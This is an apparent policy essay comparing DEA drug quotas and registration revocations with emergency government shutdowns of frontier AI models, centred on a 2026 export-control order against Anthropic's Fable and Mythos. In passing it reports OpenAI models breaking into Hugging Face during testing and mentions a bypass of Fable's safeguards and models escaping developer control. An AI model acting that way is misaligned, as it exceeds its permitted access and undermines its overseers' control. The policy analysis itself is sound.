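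Manufacturers can prepare for late quotas by keeping more stock, but DEA has reduced the amount they may hold. Anson reports that a lawyer for one manufacturer warned DEA in 2019 that the lower limit would make shortages more likely and do little to prevent diversion. Injectable fentanyl and hydromorphone have since been in short supply for years, which Anson attributes partly to low stocks.

Larger reserves of injectables could be kept as a precaution with little effect on each opioid's quota, since a six-month reserve would take less than 2.5 percent of a year's total. Anson adds that these two drugs are rarely diverted.

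An AI company's nearest equivalent to a drug reserve is an older model that it keeps running, with enough spare chips to serve everyone who has to switch. Fable already does something similar when its filters pass users to another model. Unlike patients whose pharmacy has run out of a drug, these users still get something, though the answer is worse.

#### Deadlines

Deadlines have worked best for routine requests. According to its own analysis, DEA was generally answering quota applications within four weeks by late 2016. GAO reports that in 2018 DEA agreed to answer FDA's requests for help with shortages within 48 hours.

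Deadlines have worked less well for larger decisions. Congress moved the annual deadline for manufacturers' quotas from 1 October to 1 December, but DEA still missed it for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Enforcement Administration Set to Increase Registered Marijuana Manufacturers for Research Purposes* describes a 2015 law that gave DEA deadlines for acting on applications to make Schedule I drugs for research. The marijuana growers who applied in 2016 still waited years.

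A deadline would be more effective if missing it had an automatic consequence. For example, Congress could let each manufacturer begin January with a quarter of its previous year's quota whenever the DEA was late setting the new one. Automatic approval would be reckless for a new customer seeking the most dangerous AI model, but a hospital that already had access could keep that access while a regulator considered its renewal.

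#### Research exemptions

DEA can allow for research even under a strict cap. The 2026 order allows 12,000 grams of MDMA and 1,200 grams of LSD, far more than the usual Schedule I quota. When drug companies asked for enough Schedule I material for clinical trials, DEA checked the requests against the manufacturers the companies had hired and concluded that the quotas were sufficient. *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027* (Angell, 2026) reports that DEA has since proposed much larger 2027 quotas for certain psychedelics.

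An AI law could similarly reserve some access for outside researchers. They could study a model with its filters off on the developer's computers, so the weights would stay there. An independent panel could judge their proposals and explain any refusals. The developer could object on security grounds, but it would have to persuade the panel.

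## Can a licence be taken from a supplier that everyone needs?

A licence gives a regulator power over a company only if the regulator is willing to revoke it. Revoking it is hard when hospitals depend on the company, and harder if nobody else makes the product. The DEA spent almost six years on a case against one large drug wholesaler, then let it stay in business. By contrast, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, and two of the world's most capable AI models were offline by that night.

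### How DEA revokes a registration

Under section 824 of title 21, DEA can suspend or revoke a company's registration if the company has lied about something important in its application, been convicted of a felony involving controlled drugs, lost its state licence, or been excluded by the government from health programmes such as Medicare. The fifth and broadest ground is that the company has acted in a way that makes its registration contrary to the public interest, for example by failing to prevent diversion.

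The ordinary procedure has five steps:

1. DEA sends the company an "order to show cause", which explains the case against it and gives it at least 30 days to answer.
2. The company may propose a plan to correct its faults, and DEA must consider whether the plan justifies dropping or postponing the case.
3. If the company wants a hearing, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision.
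4. The DEA Administrator makes the decision and may reject the recommendation, as happened to Lyle Craker.
5. The company can ask a federal appeals court to review the result.

Neither the law nor DEA's rules set a deadline for the fourth step, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another Mystery Solved*.

In an emergency, DEA can suspend the registration when it opens the case, so the company must stop handling controlled drugs before a judge has heard its side. The suspension normally lasts until the case ends, including any appeal.

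Before 2016, DEA could suspend a registration immediately whenever it found "an imminent danger to the public health or safety". The law did not define that phrase, according to Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015). The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act, which drug distributors had lobbied for, added a definition. DEA must now find "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that, without an immediate suspension, someone will die, suffer serious harm or abuse a drug, according to Civic Source's *21 U.S.C. § 824*. The Act also introduced the correction plans, but DEA can order an emergency suspension without waiting for one, according to the legal reference site CustomsMobile.

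DEA can meet this test more easily against a doctor who is selling prescriptions than against a wholesaler. A wholesaler's surplus pills may pass through several pharmacies over several months before they harm anybody, so DEA may struggle to show that the threat is immediate. But the definition also covers drug abuse, which is easier to predict than a death, and DEA suspended a large wholesaler two years after the law changed.

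The separate law on import registrations still has the older, looser wording, as CustomsMobile shows. DEA could apparently suspend Stepan's registration to import coca leaf under that standard, but it would have to meet the 2016 test to suspend the company's registration to make cocaine.

### Morris & Dickson

The wholesaler was Morris & Dickson of Shreveport, Louisiana, which had about 600 employees and about $4 billion in annual revenue, according to PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* (2024). DEA suspended its registrations in 2018 and moved to revoke them. A federal court blocked the suspension within days, and DEA withdrew it, so the company kept shipping opioids while the revocation case continued.

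DEA (2019) announced in May of that year that the company had agreed to pay a $22 million civil penalty. An administrative law judge also recommended in 2019 that its licence be revoked, but DEA took nearly four years to act on the recommendation. In May 2023 DEA's Administrator, Anne Milgram, ordered the revocation, finding "long-term, egregious failures" in the company's controls. The company had not told DEA about thousands of unusually large orders of oxycodone and hydrocodone.

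Even then, Milgram delayed the revocation until 28 August to leave time for a settlement, according to Policy & Medicine (2023). The two sides settled the following February. Morris & Dickson admitted wrongdoing, gave up one of its two registrations, forfeited $19 million and accepted five years of extra reporting, according to DEA (2024). Morris & Dickson (2024) thanked DEA for recognising five years of work on its system for monitoring suspicious orders.

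The $19 million was less than two days' revenue, but that comparison understates the penalty because wholesalers keep only a small part of their revenue as profit. If Morris & Dickson earned 1 percent on its sales, the 2019 and 2024 payments together equalled about a year's profit.

### Did their importance protect the companies?

Mallinckrodt, once the only bulk maker of cocaine hydrochloride in the US, paid $35 million in 2017 to settle federal claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders and had kept poor records. It didn't lose a registration. Its St. Louis drug business, now called SpecGx, was still applying to import coca leaf and raw opium in February 2026.

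The delay in revoking Morris & Dickson's registration may explain its settlement better than the company's importance does. Anson reports in *Drug Distributor Surrenders DEA License Over Opioid Sales* that the company supplied hospitals and pharmacies in 27 states and argued that revocation would in effect put it out of business. But larger wholesalers could probably have taken over most of its customers. FDA Law Blog pointed out that it is awkward to revoke a registration after letting the company use it for more than three years. The company had also had time to improve, so DEA would have been closing a better business than the one it had charged.

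DEA's choice of penalties was limited too. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that the agency can't impose fines in its own proceedings, so it usually seeks suspension or revocation and refers cases that deserve a fine to the Justice Department. DEA could obtain $19 million from Morris & Dickson only because the company agreed to it. Having the power to close a company but not to fine it gives an agency a strong reason to settle.

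Mallinckrodt is more likely than a wholesaler to have been too important to close, because a hospital can change wholesalers more easily than the country can replace an opioid factory. But fines are a common penalty for poor reporting, so Mallinckrodt's fine doesn't prove that the DEA feared a shortage.

The number of suppliers certainly affects what revocation would cost. Suppose n companies of equal size make a drug, and each could increase its output by a fraction s. If DEA closes one, the others can replace its output when

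(n − 1) × s ≥ 1

If one of five equal-sized companies loses its registration, the other four each need 25 percent spare capacity to replace its output. If there are only two companies, the other has to double its output, and if there is only one, no company is left to increase production. The remaining companies would also need more quota, because a company's quota lapses with its registration and DEA would have to reassign that amount.

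DEA can sometimes avoid closing a whole company, since it registers each site separately. Morris & Dickson kept handling controlled drugs at one of its two distribution centres. Under a 2017 settlement, McKesson temporarily stopped selling controlled drugs from four of its centres but kept the rest open.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that, "until further notice," it needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

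The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. Companies that had built Fable into their own software faced a sudden interruption. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

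Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* described the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

It was procedurally easier for Commerce to impose the licence requirement than it would have been to grant a licence under it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the order, and that none had to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, according to S&P Global (2026).

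### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither clearly supports his order. One concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered the citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but doesn't establish that using a model is an export.

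Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count. An ordinary Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code.

Commerce could argue that a model's answers are enough to count as a release of the model, because a rival can use them to train a copy by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Export rules control the release of source code (the version programmers read) to foreigners in the United States. They exclude object code (the version computers run), even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

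The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the government's legal authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

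A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the judges may never have to decide whether the order was legal. Short, severe orders can escape review this way even when their legal basis is weak.

### How dangerous was the fault?

Lutnick's letter didn't explain what the danger was. Officials told Anthropic separately that they were worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said that the finding could help someone make a working cyberweapon, and that the government turned to export controls only after asking Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, which it refused to do. Politico had also reported requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amazon is a major investor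 in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the software flaws Fable had identified were simple and already known. In later tests, it found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, switching off Fable did little for public safety, since an attacker could have used one of those models instead.

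Anthropic also reported that the government's own AI testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting the evidence this way, and the government didn't set out its own evidence in the letter. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick what risk justified the order, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

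Officials may have had a second concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says they worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would explain a ban on foreigners better than the fault in Fable does, because an American criminal could exploit that fault too. Officials may also have chosen export law simply because it let them act immediately.

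Some observers suspected that the government issued the order to punish Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe it. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

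### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos again. He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the fault. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had assessed "diversion risks". Diversion is also the DEA's main worry about cocaine. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

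According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that in more than 99 percent of cases stopped the method Amazon had reported, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models, tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work towards a common, voluntary industry standard.

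Anthropic's importance didn't prevent the shutdown, but it probably helped end it. Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Allies had lost a tool they used for cyber defence, and selected American institutions got Mythos back before the public got Fable.

The shutdown was also less disruptive because users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to OpenAI. If only one developer were licensed, its customers could fall back only on its older models. The government might have to stop those too if its complaint was about the company's security rather than a particular model.

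### What a shutdown leaves behind

| | What the government can stop or take | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A drug maker | Its registration, quota and stock | Drugs it has already sold |
| A model on the developer's computers | Customers' access, within hours | The weights, and perhaps use by the developer's staff |
| A model whose weights are public | Official downloads and further releases | Every copy that people have made |

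When DEA suspends or revokes a company's registration, it can seal or seize the company's drugs. According to PolicyRisk, the company generally can't move or sell them until the appeals are over, and if the company loses, the government keeps them. DEA has the same power over importers, so it could seal or seize Stepan's coca leaf as well as its cocaine.

A developer can switch off a hosted model much faster than DEA can empty a warehouse, and can restore it just as easily. Fable came back without anybody rebuilding it. But its weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the order applied only to foreigners, so it didn't forbid American employees from using both models.

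That would be a serious gap if the danger came from the model's own behaviour, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The order would then need to stop internal use and make the developer seal the weights, and an inspector would have to look for other copies.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after that break-in (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident. CyberScoop warned that fixing the problem "won't be that simple". A developer can install a switch only on computers it controls, which would not include those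 of someone who stole a model.

Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, but an official recall might still do some good. Hosting sites could remove the files, and law-abiding companies would probably stop using them. The recall would be least effective against its main targets, criminals and hostile governments, because they would keep their copies.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico revealed a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft was its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

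The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model under the bill.

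Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess the developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that the 72 hours would start at the end of the assessment, not when the evaluator discovered the danger.

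Anthropic's leaked draft bill infuriated some of its usual allies. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

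The threshold of 50 people in Anthropic's draft bill, which attracted attention, is almost the same as the one in the FRONTIER Act. The bills differ more in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could stop a model for up to 45 days and the developer would have to challenge the order, whereas Anthropic's draft would normally keep the model available while Commerce tried to convince a judge.

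The events of June are the best argument for the draft. If Commerce had needed a court order, it would have had to show its evidence before anyone lost access, and it would probably have failed to get the order if Anthropic's account of the fault is right. But requiring a court order first would be dangerous when the evidence is strong and the harm could come within hours. The 2016 drug law at least lets DEA act before a hearing once it has found an immediate threat.

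Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the policy framework that the company had promoted since June, but this is only partly true. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) listed court enforcement as one option, and suggested that the government might issue a provisional order in an emergency if a court could reverse it later. It also proposed exploring whether to license evaluators and assign the best evaluators to developers at random, which would answer much of Bullock's criticism. The framework covered the risk that AI could speed up its own development in dangerous areas, which is missing from the draft bill's three sources of harm.

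Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough." That change wouldn't settle who has to go to court first. It is also unclear whether the bill would stop Commerce from using export controls again, since that power comes from a different law.

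### What a workable procedure would need

A useful emergency power would have to be much faster than DEA's case against Morris & Dickson and give the developer more protection than Lutnick's letter did. Congress could combine parts of the existing proposals:

1. Commerce issues a written order covering the narrowest set of models, functions or users that would remove the danger. It gives its reasons, showing any secret evidence to a judge.
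2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer can realistically carry it out. Anthropic might not have had to cut off Americans if it had had time to check who they were.
3. A judge reviews the order within days. The developer can't use the model internally in the meantime if its own behaviour is the danger.
4. Testers whom the government assigns check whether rival models have the same fault. Those that do get the same treatment.
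5. Commerce either proves its case by a fixed date or lifts the order.

A dangerous model could return to use on the fixed date if officials or judges were slow. Congress could let a judge extend the deadline when the government showed it needed more time to test the model. Without any deadline, a temporary order could last for years, which would hurt an AI developer far more than a drug company whose product changes little.

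The government would also need penalties short of a shutdown. Anthropic's framework suggests fines, and a ban on releasing new models until the developer corrects its violations. The ban is especially promising for a supplier that everyone needs, because it would hurt the company without taking anything away from existing users. DEA could do something similar by refusing to increase a drug maker's quota.

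For an exclusive developer, Congress could go further and let the government replace the managers while the service continued. American bank regulators do this when a bank fails, often over a weekend, so that customers can still get their money on Monday. Replacing the managers would suit a developer that had lied to inspectors or neglected its security. If the model itself were dangerous, even new managers would have to switch it off, and hospitals and other essential users would need an older model that the government already trusted.
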